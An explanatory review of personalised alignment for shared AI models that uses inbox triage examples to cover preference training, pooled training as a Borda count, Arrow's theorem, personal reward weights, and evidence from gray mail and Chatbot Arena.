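# Aligning Shared AI Models to an Individual User's Preferences

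## Shared models, pooled preferences and the individual user

A developer typically trains an AI model once, tunes it on the judgements of many people and serves it to millions of users. Personalisation means using information about one user to change how this shared model behaves for that user. Search engines, advertisers and online shops have done something similar for decades, mostly by re-ordering existing items according to clicks and purchases. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* that a language model also has to write the response, and that the evidence about a person now includes whole conversations.

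The need to align a model to the individual user is clearest in triage, which means deciding which incoming items need attention now, later or never. Whether an email is urgent or junk depends on the reader. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) objects that the phrase "human preferences" hides the fact that people's desires differ and sometimes conflict. Yet developers usually tune a shared model by pooled preference training, which treats many people's judgements as if they came from one person.

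### How preference training works

Preference training starts from a model that can already follow instructions. In the standard recipe, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people compare two outputs for the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs by how much it predicts people will prefer them. They then tune the original model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Comparisons are practical because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. However, comparisons lose information. Even when an interface lets people rate the strength of a preference on a five- or eight-point scale, developers often reduce the rating to a win or loss. The preferred output may also be incorrect, since it only had to be better than the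 other one.

The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices. If output A has the score r_A and output B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of winning. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, which here is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 per cent, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Comparisons can therefore establish an order but not a zero point, and a triage system needs a cut-off as well as an order.

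*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the usual objective for the tuning step, which is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty, with strength τ, for drifting away from the model's earlier behaviour. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(r/τ), where r is the output's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

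Suppose 70 per cent of people always prefer A and 30 per cent always prefer B. The best-fitting score gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, the same as if every person picked A 70 per cent of the time. If the untuned model produced A and B equally often, the tuned model produces A 70 per cent of the time when τ is 1. When τ is 0.1, the odds of A over B rise to (7/3)^10, or roughly 4,800 to one, so the 30 per cent who prefer B almost never get it.

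Liu and colleagues point out that the standard formula assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. One common fix gives each annotator a number β that multiplies the score gap, so that some people count as more reliable judges than others. This helps with carelessness but does much less for honest disagreement, because a positive β changes how predictable a person's choices are without ever reversing the order of two options.

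### One inbox, two users

Ruth and Tomas work at a small manufacturer. Ruth pays the firm's bills and collects her daughter from school. Tomas follows the market for the firm, and his partner deals with their son's school. One morning they both receive the same four messages, but they would like to read them in different orders.

| Message | Ruth's order | Tomas's order |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoice | 1 | 4 |
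| Manager's thread | 2 | 1 |
| School notice | 3 | 3 |
| Industry newsletter | 4 | 2 |

Four messages make six pairs, and Ruth and Tomas agree on only two of them. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to an equal number of comparisons from each person, covering every pair, will rank the messages by total wins. The manager's thread wins five of its six comparisons, the invoice three, and the school notice and the newsletter two each. The result is acceptable to Ruth, though it puts her invoice one place too low. Tomas finds the message he needs least in second place and the newsletter he wanted tied for last. Ranking by share of wins is a Borda count, a rule from voting theory, and theorists have linked pooled preference training to it more generally. More comparisons from the same two people would only make the estimate of this compromise more precise.

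People can also agree on the order and still want different things done, because they weigh missed items and false alarms differently. Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a workshop paper from 2000, worked out the rule for junk mail. If losing a good message is λ times worse than letting an unwanted one through, the filter should block a message only when the probability that it is unwanted exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The value of λ depends on what happens to blocked mail. If the system deletes it, they thought 999 reasonable, which puts the threshold at 0.999. If the system returns the message and asks the sender to post it again to a private address, λ can be 9, with a threshold of 0.9. If it only flags the message, the two errors are about equally bad, so λ is 1 and the threshold falls to 0.5. Their test collection held 481 spam messages among 2,893,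 so at λ = 999 losing a single good message would have made the filter, by their own measure, worse than no filter.

The same arithmetic leads to different decisions for Ruth and Tomas from the same estimate, and both decisions are right. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the school notice can safely be ignored. If Ruth misses an early closing, a child is left waiting at the gate, so her λ is 9 and the notice stays in view. Tomas's partner will have seen the notice anyway, so his λ is 1 and the system should put it away.

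A user's preferences about alerts also depend on the situation. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), a paper on email research at Microsoft in the late 1990s, weighs the loss from delaying a message against the loss from interrupting the user. The first grows with every hour the message waits, and the second depends on whether the user is in a meeting, writing, travelling or catching up. An alert is worthwhile when waiting until the user next looks at the inbox would lose more than interrupting now. If the manager's thread loses Ruth two units per hour of delay and she will look again in an hour, waiting loses two units. Interrupting her loses half a unit while she clears her mail and five units while she gives a presentation. If her calendar makes the presentation 80 per cent likely, the expected loss from an alert is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 4.1 units, so the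 message should wait. An hour later, the same message might be worth an alert.

In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly note that the style of chat answer that suits one person changes with the occasion. But Guan and colleagues observe that most studies hold a user's stated preferences constant across contexts, because a system that lets them vary is complicated to build.

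### Why triage is harder than chat

A user who dislikes a chatbot's answer can see it, and can rephrase the question or complain. Triage removes that opportunity. If a filter sends Tomas's newsletter to a folder he never opens, he doesn't correct it, and the system records no mistake.

Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting, because a taster finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) gives the example of spam filtering, where users often do not check mail classified as spam and the learner gets feedback only on what it lets through. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) summarise how many mistakes the learner can expect to make in the worst case, even when one of the rules available to it fits the user perfectly. Depending on how rich the set of rules is, the expected number of mistakes levels off, grows with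 the square root of the number of items, or grows in proportion to the number of items. Under square-root growth, four times as much mail leads to roughly twice as many mistakes. Their own contribution is to let the learner choose which item to judge next, as an assistant working through a backlog could. This adds another possible rate, with mistakes growing no faster than the logarithm of the number of items.

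Worst-case bounds can overstate the problem in a real inbox. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) reports that this kind of feedback can severely impair older algorithms such as the Perceptron, which adjusts only after a known mistake. Margin-based learners, which look for a boundary with clear space on either side, performed well without modification because they already explore to some extent. But exploring means showing users messages they may not want. To find out whether Tomas has started to care about invoices, a system has to show him some that it predicts he won't want.

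Hidden mail may not disappear as completely as the theory assumes. In a Virus Bulletin poll of more than 1,000 visitors to its website, 52 per cent regularly looked through their spam folder for good mail and only 12 per cent never did (*More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering*, 2008). Readers of a security publication are probably more watchful than most. Taylor and Fingal (2007), in *The War Against Spam*, had the impression that users of Google's filter rarely felt the need to check, and took this as a sign of the filter's precision. It could equally mean that users trusted the filter without testing it. Both reports are old, and both concern a spam folder, which users can open and check. There is no such folder for messages ranked fortieth in a list or left out of an inbox assistant's morning summary.

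The two errors therefore produce unequal feedback. Users mark unwanted messages in the inbox as junk, but they usually say nothing when a wanted message goes to the junk folder. A system that counts silence as approval will tend to hide more and more mail. One remedy is to occasionally ask users to judge a random sample of their mail, including messages the filter would have hidden.

### Learning about one person

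Evidence about a user comes from explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user states, such as a correction, a rating, a thumbs-down, or an instruction like "always show me invoices". Implicit feedback is evidence a system infers from behaviour, such as opening a message, ignoring it, or asking a chatbot the same question twice.

Explicit feedback is easy to use. Guan and colleagues represent a user's stated preference for each feature of an item as a number between −1 and 1. Multiplying each number by the item's rating on that feature and adding the products gives the user's overall judgement. Suppose Tomas gives industry news +0.8 and payments due −0.3, and the newsletter rates 0.9 on industry news and 0.1 on payments due. His total is 0.72 − 0.03, or 0.69. Ruth gives industry news −0.4 and payments due +0.9, so her total for the same newsletter is −0.27. The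 numbers are hard to get because people seldom volunteer their preferences, often cannot put them into words, and are sometimes unaware of them.

Behavioural data is plentiful but hard to interpret. Ruth may leave an invoice unopened until Friday because that is when she pays bills, and a system that equates speed with importance will wrongly infer that the invoice matters little to her. Lambert lists page-viewing time and closed tabs among the proxies that can enter preference data without anybody examining how they interact with the setting they came from. Ziems and colleagues connect the problem to the economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences. Their example is a student whose behaviour suggests a preference for direct answers, although hints would better serve the aim of learning the subject. Similarly, Tomas might open every newsletter but wish that he did not.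 Better statistics cannot settle which of the two preferences a system should serve, since that is a decision about what the system is for.

A system has neither kind of evidence about a new user. The problem of serving someone about whom a system has little or no information is called the cold start. Xie and colleagues add that one person's interactions often remain too few to learn from long afterwards, and that designers therefore use data from groups of users with similar tastes. Pooled preferences remain useful as a starting point for personalisation. A newcomer to Ruth's firm would get the pooled order first, then perhaps an order typical of people who pay invoices, and only later one of their own.

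### Where personal information can sit

Whatever a system learns about Ruth has to live somewhere, and designers have five main choices.

- Memory is text about the user, for example a note that invoices come first except in the week of the audit, which the model reads when it answers.
- User weights are a short list of numbers saying how much one user values each feature that the shared model recognises.
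- An adapter is a small set of extra parameters, less than 1 per cent of the model's total in the designs that Guan and colleagues survey, which developers train on one user's data and attach to the frozen shared model.
- A personal threshold is the score above which an item counts as important, or as junk, for one user.
- The user's own device can hold any of these and can do the learning too, so that the raw messages need not leave it.

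Ziems and colleagues see no single best way to personalise a language model; the choice depends on the data, the computing budget and how much personalisation the task requires. A written memory can take effect as soon as Ruth types an instruction, but the model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Training on one person's data can capture habits she never put into words, but it needs a lot of data, costs more to run, and may fit chance patterns in a few weeks' mail. A threshold needs the least evidence because it is a single number, but changing it cannot move Tomas's newsletter above the invoice.

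## Theory of pooling and of learning individual preferences

When one model learned from Ruth's and Tomas's comparisons together, it ranked their messages by total wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this happens with any number of people and options. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but never reaches the reward model. In pooled preference training, the identity of the person answering is hidden context.

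### Why pooled training produces a Borda count

An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against each option, averaged over all the options. A theorem states that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model for pooled data scores option a above option b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to come up, and a model that can give each option any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others.

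Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof and trace its main equation to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments in 1929. At the best fit, a small change to any one score cannot reduce the total penalty, so the slope of the penalty is zero for every option a. Working out that slope gives

Σ_b 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b))) = Σ_b p(a, b)

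The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if it meets every option once, and the right side is the number a wins on average in the data. (A meeting with itself counts as half a win on both sides.) The model therefore matches each option's total, though it may be wrong about particular pairs. Since every option faces the same opponents, its predicted total depends only on its own score and rises with it. An option with more actual wins must then have a higher score.

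Suppose 100 users compare three messages: a thread from a manager (A), an invoice (B) and an industry newsletter (C). The ranking is C > A > B for 55 users and A > B > C for the other 45.

| Message | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, manager's thread | – | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| C, newsletter | 0.55 | 0.55 | – | 1.10 |
| B, invoice | 0.00 | – | 0.45 | 0.45 |

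The pooled model puts A first, even though a majority wants C first. Solving the three equations places A about 0.53 above C, so the model predicts that A will beat C 63 per cent of the time, although the true figure is 45 per cent. Tuning makes the error worse. If the untuned model offered A and C equally often and τ is 0.1, the tuned model offers A about 200 times as often as C.

Nobody ranks A last, whereas 45 users rank C last. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over options that divide people, and that its critics think it rewards blandness. A would be a reasonable compromise if the firm had room for only one message on a noticeboard. No compromise is needed for inboxes, because 55 people can see the newsletter first while the other 45 see the manager's thread first.

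### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Comparisons collected from real mail will not cover every pair equally. The version of the theorem that Halpern and colleagues prove weights each rival by how often it comes up. With that weighting, the manager's thread (A) stays ahead of the newsletter (C) only if invoices make up more than a tenth of the messages drawn for comparison. A burst of near-identical invoices could therefore move the thread above the newsletter even though no one's opinion of either has changed.

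Developers can also change the voting rule, sometimes without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce the answers for each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Under this rule, C would come first because it beats both A and B. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design penalties for the fitting step that approximate the Copeland rule and another voting rule, Kemeny's. They want developers to choose the rule openly. But no rule that produces a single order can give both groups the order they want.

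The assumption that the model can score each option freely is the furthest from practice, since a real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, if the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, the best-fitting model can rank one option above another even when every person prefers the second. This happens because the weights that fit most of the comparisons get that pair wrong. An unrestricted Borda count always ranks the unanimously preferred option higher.

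Pooling also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, a familiar weakness of Borda voting that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the example, the 55 newsletter readers could pretend to rank the messages C > B > A. The manager's thread would fall to 0.90 and the invoice would rise to 1.00, leaving the newsletter first with 1.10. A user whose feedback affected only their own inbox would gain nothing by misreporting.

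### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which option someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Pooled training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often, which saves the majority a little time but may leave poorer students unable to afford college. The same could happen to Ruth's notice of an early school closing if most of her colleagues have no children.

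More data would not solve this. Suppose hiding the notice is worth 0 to everyone at two firms. At one firm, showing it is worth 3 to half the staff and −1 to the rest; at the other, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. On average, showing the notice benefits staff at the first firm and harms them at the second, but comparisons split 50–50 at both. Siththaranjan and colleagues use these numbers to prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank options correctly by average benefit.

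They also show that pooling recovers the order of average benefit when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, because the Borda order then agrees with it. That condition might be roughly true of small differences in wording, but it describes triage poorly, since people hardly disagree about a lottery scam and disagree a great deal about a school notice.

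Their proposed remedy is a reward model that gives each option a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful response in one half and the less harmful response in the other. In one version of the method, the text of the responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77 per cent for the harmlessness half. When they mixed the halves without labels, the figure fell to 53 per cent. A developer can therefore use the method to detect that something unrecorded is dividing people, but the system cannot use it to determine which side Ruth is on.

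To learn the mix of preference types in a population, a system has to know which answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues note that with one comparison per person, a population of indifferent people looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix.

### Arrow's theorem and the case for shared standards

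Some writers make a more sweeping argument against pooling and base it on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings into one group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
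- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- There is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how individuals order those two.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting on each pair fails because it can produce a cycle. If three users rank messages A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

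*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem directly to training on human feedback. It concludes that any voting rule for designing an AI system that meets the theorem's other conditions must give all authority to one person. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses the theorem as motivation but concedes that its formal conditions do not transfer directly, because Arrow dealt with rankings of separate options whereas preference training fits continuous scores to probabilities. She argues that one lesson still carries over, which is that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral between values.

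That weaker claim is right, and the Borda theorem supports it better than Arrow's theorem does. Under ideal conditions, pooled training is a Borda count, which meets the first four of Arrow's conditions and violates the last. If the 45 users who rank the messages A > B > C move the invoice (B) to last place, their ranking becomes A > C > B. Nobody has changed their view of A against C, but C's total rises from 1.10 to 1.55 while A's stays at 1.45, so the newsletter (C) overtakes the manager's thread (A).

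Whether this is a fault is debatable. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) uses the same percentages to argue that Arrow's last condition is too strict. Maskin reasons that someone who ranks the invoice between the thread and the newsletter probably sees a wider gap between those two than someone who ranks them side by side, and that a fair rule may take this into account. He therefore lets the group's order of two options also depend on how many others each person places between them. The Borda count is then the only rule that satisfies this relaxed condition, Arrow's other conditions, and a few more that nearly all voting rules meet. Maskin assumed a continuum of voters, and *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extended the result to a finite number.

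Arrow's theorem can lead to a defence of the rule that pooled training approximates. In an inbox, though, the number of messages ranked between two others is weak evidence that the user strongly prefers one of the two to the other, since several similar newsletters may just have arrived that morning.

The theorem also doesn't rule out every sensible shared setting. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points to the large literature on what becomes possible when Arrow's conditions are relaxed. In one of the best-known cases, preferences have a single peak. If each user has an ideal number of alerts per day and likes other numbers less the further they are from it, majority voting produces no cycles when the number of voters is odd, and the median user's ideal wins. With ideals of 2, 5 and 20 alerts, the group would settle on 5. That could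 be a good default for a new user, but it would still be far too few for the user who wanted 20.

Gârbacea's case for personalisation rests on people like that. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer caveats, she argues, training on the average produces a direct model that suits the minority badly. She adds that someone in the minority on several such questions gets a model that is wrong for them in several ways. She considers the objection that most users already seem satisfied, and answers that they have never had a personalised system to compare with. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that a personalised system would do better.

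The objection that personalisation undermines shared standards is harder to answer. When everyone gets the same model, people know what to expect, and regulators can test one system and hold its developer responsible for it. Personalised versions could each fail differently. Gârbacea calls the choice between personalisation and shared standards a false dichotomy. She argues that a system can adapt its style and emphasis while keeping common rules on accuracy and safety, and that today's shared models already behave inconsistently. She proposes deciding what to personalise by whether a behaviour mainly affects the user or also affects others.

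This line can be hard to draw in triage. Putting Tomas's newsletter first affects only Tomas, and a warning about a fraudulent message should plainly not depend on his tastes. But if the system hides an invoice because he never opens invoices, a supplier may go unpaid. An auditor would also need a way to check millions of different orderings. Personal systems would be easier to inspect if they all shared one model and differed only in a short list of numbers.

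### Shared features and personal weights

The usual mathematical model of a personal reward has this form. In the notation of Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, the reward that user i gets from response a in situation x is

R_i(x, a) = ⟨λ_i, φ(x, a)⟩ = λ_i1 φ_1(x, a) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, a)

Here φ is a list of J features that the shared model computes in the same way for everyone, and λ_i is the user's own list of J weights. (These weights are unrelated to the cost ratio λ in the spam rule.) The angle brackets stand for the sum of products used earlier to calculate how much Tomas liked his newsletter. This time, the system estimates both the features and the weights from users' choices, so users do not have to state any weights. It uses a separate Bradley–Terry model for each user, with scores given by R_i.

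Two features are enough to represent both groups in the earlier example. Let the 55 newsletter readers have weights of 2 for market news and 1 for action needed, and let the other 45 have weights of −1 and 1.

| Message | Market news | Action needed | Reward for the 55 | Reward for the 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, manager's thread | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, invoice | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, newsletter | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

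Each group now gets its own ranking from the same description of the messages, because the two groups give market news different weights. These weights can change the ranking in a way that the reliability number β could not.

The formula also limits what a system can learn about a person. If none of the features separates a school notice from other bulk mail, no set of weights will bring Ruth's notice to the top. Features estimated from choices also don't come with names like "market news". Doubling a feature and halving everyone's weight on it leaves every reward unchanged, as does mixing several features together and adjusting the weights to match. A short list of numbers is easy to store and compare, but its meaning may not be obvious to the user or an auditor.

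### When learning is fast

Kang asks how quickly a system can learn the features and everyone's weights together. He measures this by regret, the reward a user would have got from their best option minus the reward from the option the system ranked first:

Regret(T) = Σ_t E[R_i(x_t, best option) − R_i(x_t, option ranked first)], summed over T rounds

If a system always ranks the manager's thread first, each newsletter reader gets 1 instead of 2 and the other users lose nothing. The average regret is 0.55 per round, which adds up to 550 after 1,000 rounds. The total keeps growing at that rate because a pooled order never improves for the people it doesn't suit.

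A system that learns personal weights can do far better. Kang proves that total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs, when users are diverse enough to reveal every feature, or weighted mixture of features, that can change the best answer. A simple learning method can achieve this. After each choice, it refits the features and weights to all the data so far, then favours the options with the highest estimated rewards. Kang also proves that without enough diversity, every method in a broad class has regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. With logarithmic growth, going from 1,000 rounds to 10,000 adds about as much regret as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

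Diversity among existing users helps the system predict what a newcomer will prefer. Suppose all existing users have weights of 2 and 1, like the newsletter readers. Their choices reveal only twice the market news plus the action needed, which is 2 for the newsletter. The newsletter's features could then be either (1, 0) or (0, 2), because both give 2. For a newcomer with weights of −1 and 1, the first description gives the newsletter a reward of −1 and puts it last, while the second gives it 2 and puts it first. If some existing users had already had the newcomer's weights, their choices would have shown which description was correct.

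Kang shows that it is sufficient for users' weights to span all J dimensions, because then at least one user would notice any error in the features. With ten features, this takes at least ten users with linearly independent weights. The full condition is weaker, since the weights don't need to cover directions that never affect which option is best.

The theorem covers a fixed, finite set of users, so it does not directly apply to newcomers. It assumes that rewards follow the formula exactly and that preferences stay the same, although real preferences change. It also requires every user's favourite option to beat the runner-up by at least some minimum margin. In Kang's setting the system sees a choice in every round, whereas users of an inbox filter never react to messages they do not see. Regret depends only on the option ranked first, so the theorem offers no guarantee about the rest of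 the list or about where to set a personal threshold.

Another problem with the claim that learning is fast only when users are diverse is that Kang's proof of the slow case relies on two possible sets of preferences with nearly identical scores but different best answers. A minimum margin rules out such a pair, because two models with nearly identical scores must then choose the same best answer. For learning from a fixed collection of past comparisons, Kang derives the fast rate from the margin and some technical conditions on the models, without separately assuming diversity. It is therefore safer to read the theorem as showing that diversity is sufficient for fast learning, not that it is necessary. For people already in the data, a direction that none of them gives any weight doesn't affect their rankings anyway.

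A fixed ceiling can also be very high. Suppose that users choose between two options at a time, that rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that any model making mistakes that reduce reward fits the data worse than the true one by at least 0.1. With a moderate setting for how strongly the system favours high-scoring options, Kang's formula gives a ceiling of more than 500 million units of reward. Worst-case formulas are usually pessimistic, and regret was much lower in his simulations. With ten simulated users and ten features, it levelled off within 200,000 rounds, but that is still about 20,000 choices per user, far more than anyone will make to have their email sorted better.

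Real preference data may contain much less information about individuals than these simulations. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a method that separates a reward model into a shared part and a part for each user. It recovered individual differences that the researchers had planted in artificial data. On two real collections, PRISM and Community Alignment, the personal part did not reliably improve predictions of choices held back for testing. The researchers attribute this to the data and models they used and do not conclude that individual preferences are absent.

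## Records of people judging the same item differently

Researchers need several people's judgements of the same item to measure how far preferences differ. Email provides many such judgements because companies send the same newsletter or offer to thousands of addresses. In *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, Chang, Yih and McCann studied Hotmail messages from 2007 that they called gray mail, meaning messages that one recipient could reasonably call spam and another good.

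### Gray mail at Hotmail

More than 200,000 Hotmail volunteers labelled their own mail. At most once a day, Hotmail sent each volunteer a copy of a randomly chosen incoming message and asked whether it was spam or good. The sample included messages on their way to the junk folder, so it largely avoided the one-sided feedback that an ordinary filter gets. It missed the considerable amount of mail that Hotmail deleted immediately, such as mail from known spammers.

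The sample for April and May 2007 held 2,672,222 messages, and recipients labelled 58.1 per cent of them spam. Chang and colleagues computed a signature for each message from the words it shared with a fixed list, then grouped messages with the same signature as near-duplicate copies of one mailing. This produced 41,068 mailings with at least five labelled copies each, 848,153 messages in all.

Recipients agreed unanimously about only a third of this grouped mail. Mailings that everyone called spam made up 28.6 per cent of it, and mailings that everyone called good made up 4.6 per cent. The other 66.8 per cent had mixed labels. This gray mail made up 21.2 per cent of all the mail in the sample, or 8.1 per cent under a stricter definition that requires between 20 and 80 per cent of recipients to call the mailing spam. Both figures leave out gray mailings with fewer than five labelled copies.

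Under the looser definition, one wrong click makes a whole mailing look gray. If volunteers mislabel 2 per cent of messages at random, a mailing of 20 copies that everyone considers spam has a 33 per cent chance of getting mixed labels, but less than a 0.1 per cent chance of meeting the stricter definition. With only five copies, a single mistake is enough to meet the stricter definition, and the chance of that is about 10 per cent. The figure of 8.1 per cent is therefore more reliable, though small mailings may inflate it a little.

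Gray mail limits how accurate any shared filter can be. A filter that treats all copies of a mailing alike can do no better than follow the majority. When 3 of 20 recipients consider a mailing spam, the filter should deliver all 20 copies and accept three mistakes. Chang and colleagues counted 23,749 good messages blocked and 17,319 spam messages delivered through such mistakes. These 41,068 errors amount to 1.54 per cent of the sample, and analysing the messages' content better could not reduce them.

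That number of mistakes equals the number of mailings, and it is too low to fit the paper's other figures. Under the stricter definition, gray mailings contained about 215,000 messages. At least a fifth of the labels in them went against the majority, so even the best possible shared filter would make at least 43,000 mistakes on these alone. Under the two definitions, its total could be at most about 178,000, if the minority were half of every gray mailing and a fifth of every other mixed one. It would therefore misclassify between 1.6 and 6.7 per cent of all messages, even if it made no mistakes on ungrouped mail. Perhaps the two published counts are the numbers of mailings with a spam majority and with a good majority. The argument for a limit still holds, but 1.54 per cent understates the minimum error rate.

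Chang and colleagues also tried treating disagreement as labelling error, by giving every copy of a mailing its majority label. Relabelling the training data barely improved the filter, while relabelling the test data made it score much better even though it would have sorted users' mail exactly as before. A developer who relabels test data this way will overestimate how well a shared filter serves its users.

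### A threshold for each recipient

Their remedy was a personal threshold for junk, much as Gmail's Priority Inbox later used personal thresholds for importance. All users share one model of message content, and the system stores one extra number per user, the share of that person's mail that is spam. It blocks a message when

content odds × (user's spam odds / average spam odds) > t

Here the odds are p/(1 − p) for a probability p, and t is the common cut-off. Suppose t is 9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9, and the average spam share is 58 per cent, as in the Hotmail sample. The system then blocks a message when the content model's estimated probability of spam reaches 76 per cent for a user whose mail is 80 per cent spam, or 97 per cent for a user whose mail is 30 per cent spam.

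The system starts a new user's estimate at the average share, which it counts as one earlier label. This gives it an estimate before the user has labelled anything, but it makes the first few labels very influential. A single spam label raises the estimate from 58 to 79 per cent.

A live filter must decide whether a mailing is gray before recipients label it, so Chang and colleagues tested the method on mail from senders whose earlier messages had been between 20 and 80 per cent spam. The test covered 1,875,321 messages to 197,183 users. With 10 per cent of the good mail from these senders blocked, the shared model caught 38.2 per cent of the spam, and personal thresholds raised this to 60.8 per cent. The paper's summary gives the gain as up to 40 per cent more gray spam caught at low false-positive rates, but at this setting it is 59 per cent more, or 23 percentage points. Losing a tenth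 of good mail would be intolerable across a whole inbox, so the result applies only to this difficult part of it.

Most users never label a random sample of their mail, though some press the junk button. In a simulation where users reported one in five of the spam messages that got through, the share of spam caught rose from 37 to 43 per cent, a much smaller gain than full labels gave.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from differences in taste. A user's spam share also depends on who has their address. If spammers have found Tomas's address but not Ruth's, his filter should be stricter even if they would agree about every message. Mail from mixed senders includes obvious spam and obviously good mail as well as gray mail, so part of the improvement could come from differences in how much spam users receive. Testing only on near-identical mailings would have revealed more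 about taste, because every recipient of a mailing gets the same content.

### Personal rankings of chatbots

Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI models, shows people two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) took the 115 of its 13,383 users who had voted at least 25 times and ranked 20 models separately for each, leaving out any model the user had never judged. They compared each user's ranking with the overall ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated.

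How closely individual users' rankings matched the overall ranking depended heavily on the method used to turn votes into scores. Elo, a system from chess, moves points from the loser to the winner after each vote, and moves more when the result is surprising. Individual rankings by Elo had an average correlation of 0.43 with the overall ranking. With the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all of a user's votes at once, the average was 0.04, and 57 per cent of users had correlations below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is actively misleading for most users.

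However, a low correlation could also come from having too few votes. Each vote involves two models, so 25 votes over 20 models give each model an average of 2.5 comparisons. The average user submitted 59 queries, or about six comparisons per model. Imagine that all users have exactly the same taste, and that the models' true win rates against a random rival are evenly spaced. If V is the variance of those win rates, N the average variance of a single result and m the number of comparisons per model, then the correlation between a user's observed win rates and the true ones should be roughly

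r = √(V / (V + N/m))

| Votes by the user | Win rates from 25% to 75% | Win rates from 35% to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 59 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

Rank correlations would usually be slightly lower, as would results from unevenly distributed votes. The Elo figure of 0.43 is therefore within the range expected from people who agree completely. This doesn't prove that they agree, because the range depends on how much the models differ in quality. But Gârbacea and colleagues tested their correlations against zero, the value for unrelated rankings. To detect personal taste, they needed to show that the correlations were lower than shared taste and sparse voting would produce.

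The Bradley–Terry correlation of 0.04 is harder to interpret, and it would be unwise to treat it as a measure of individual preferences. Gârbacea and colleagues think this method is more sensitive to those preferences than Elo. But both methods used the same votes, and the Elo result shows that those votes contain information about the overall order. With so few comparisons, many models win or lose every time, so the Bradley–Terry formula has no finite best score for them. However, models that win every comparison should still finish near the top, so sparse data alone does not readily explain a correlation close to zero.

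A split-half check would show whether a user's votes can support a personal ranking. The researcher divides the votes at random into two halves, ranks the models from each half, and correlates the two rankings. If the user has a distinctive taste, these rankings should resemble each other more than they resemble a ranking from the same number of someone else's votes. In the shared-taste example with the wider range of win rates, the rankings from the two halves of a 25-vote record would correlate at only 0.11. The standard correction for halving the data, 2r/(1 + r), raises this to 0.20 for the full record. The square root of 0.20, 0.45, is about the highest correlation that the full record's ranking could have with any other ranking, including one that matched the user's taste perfectly.

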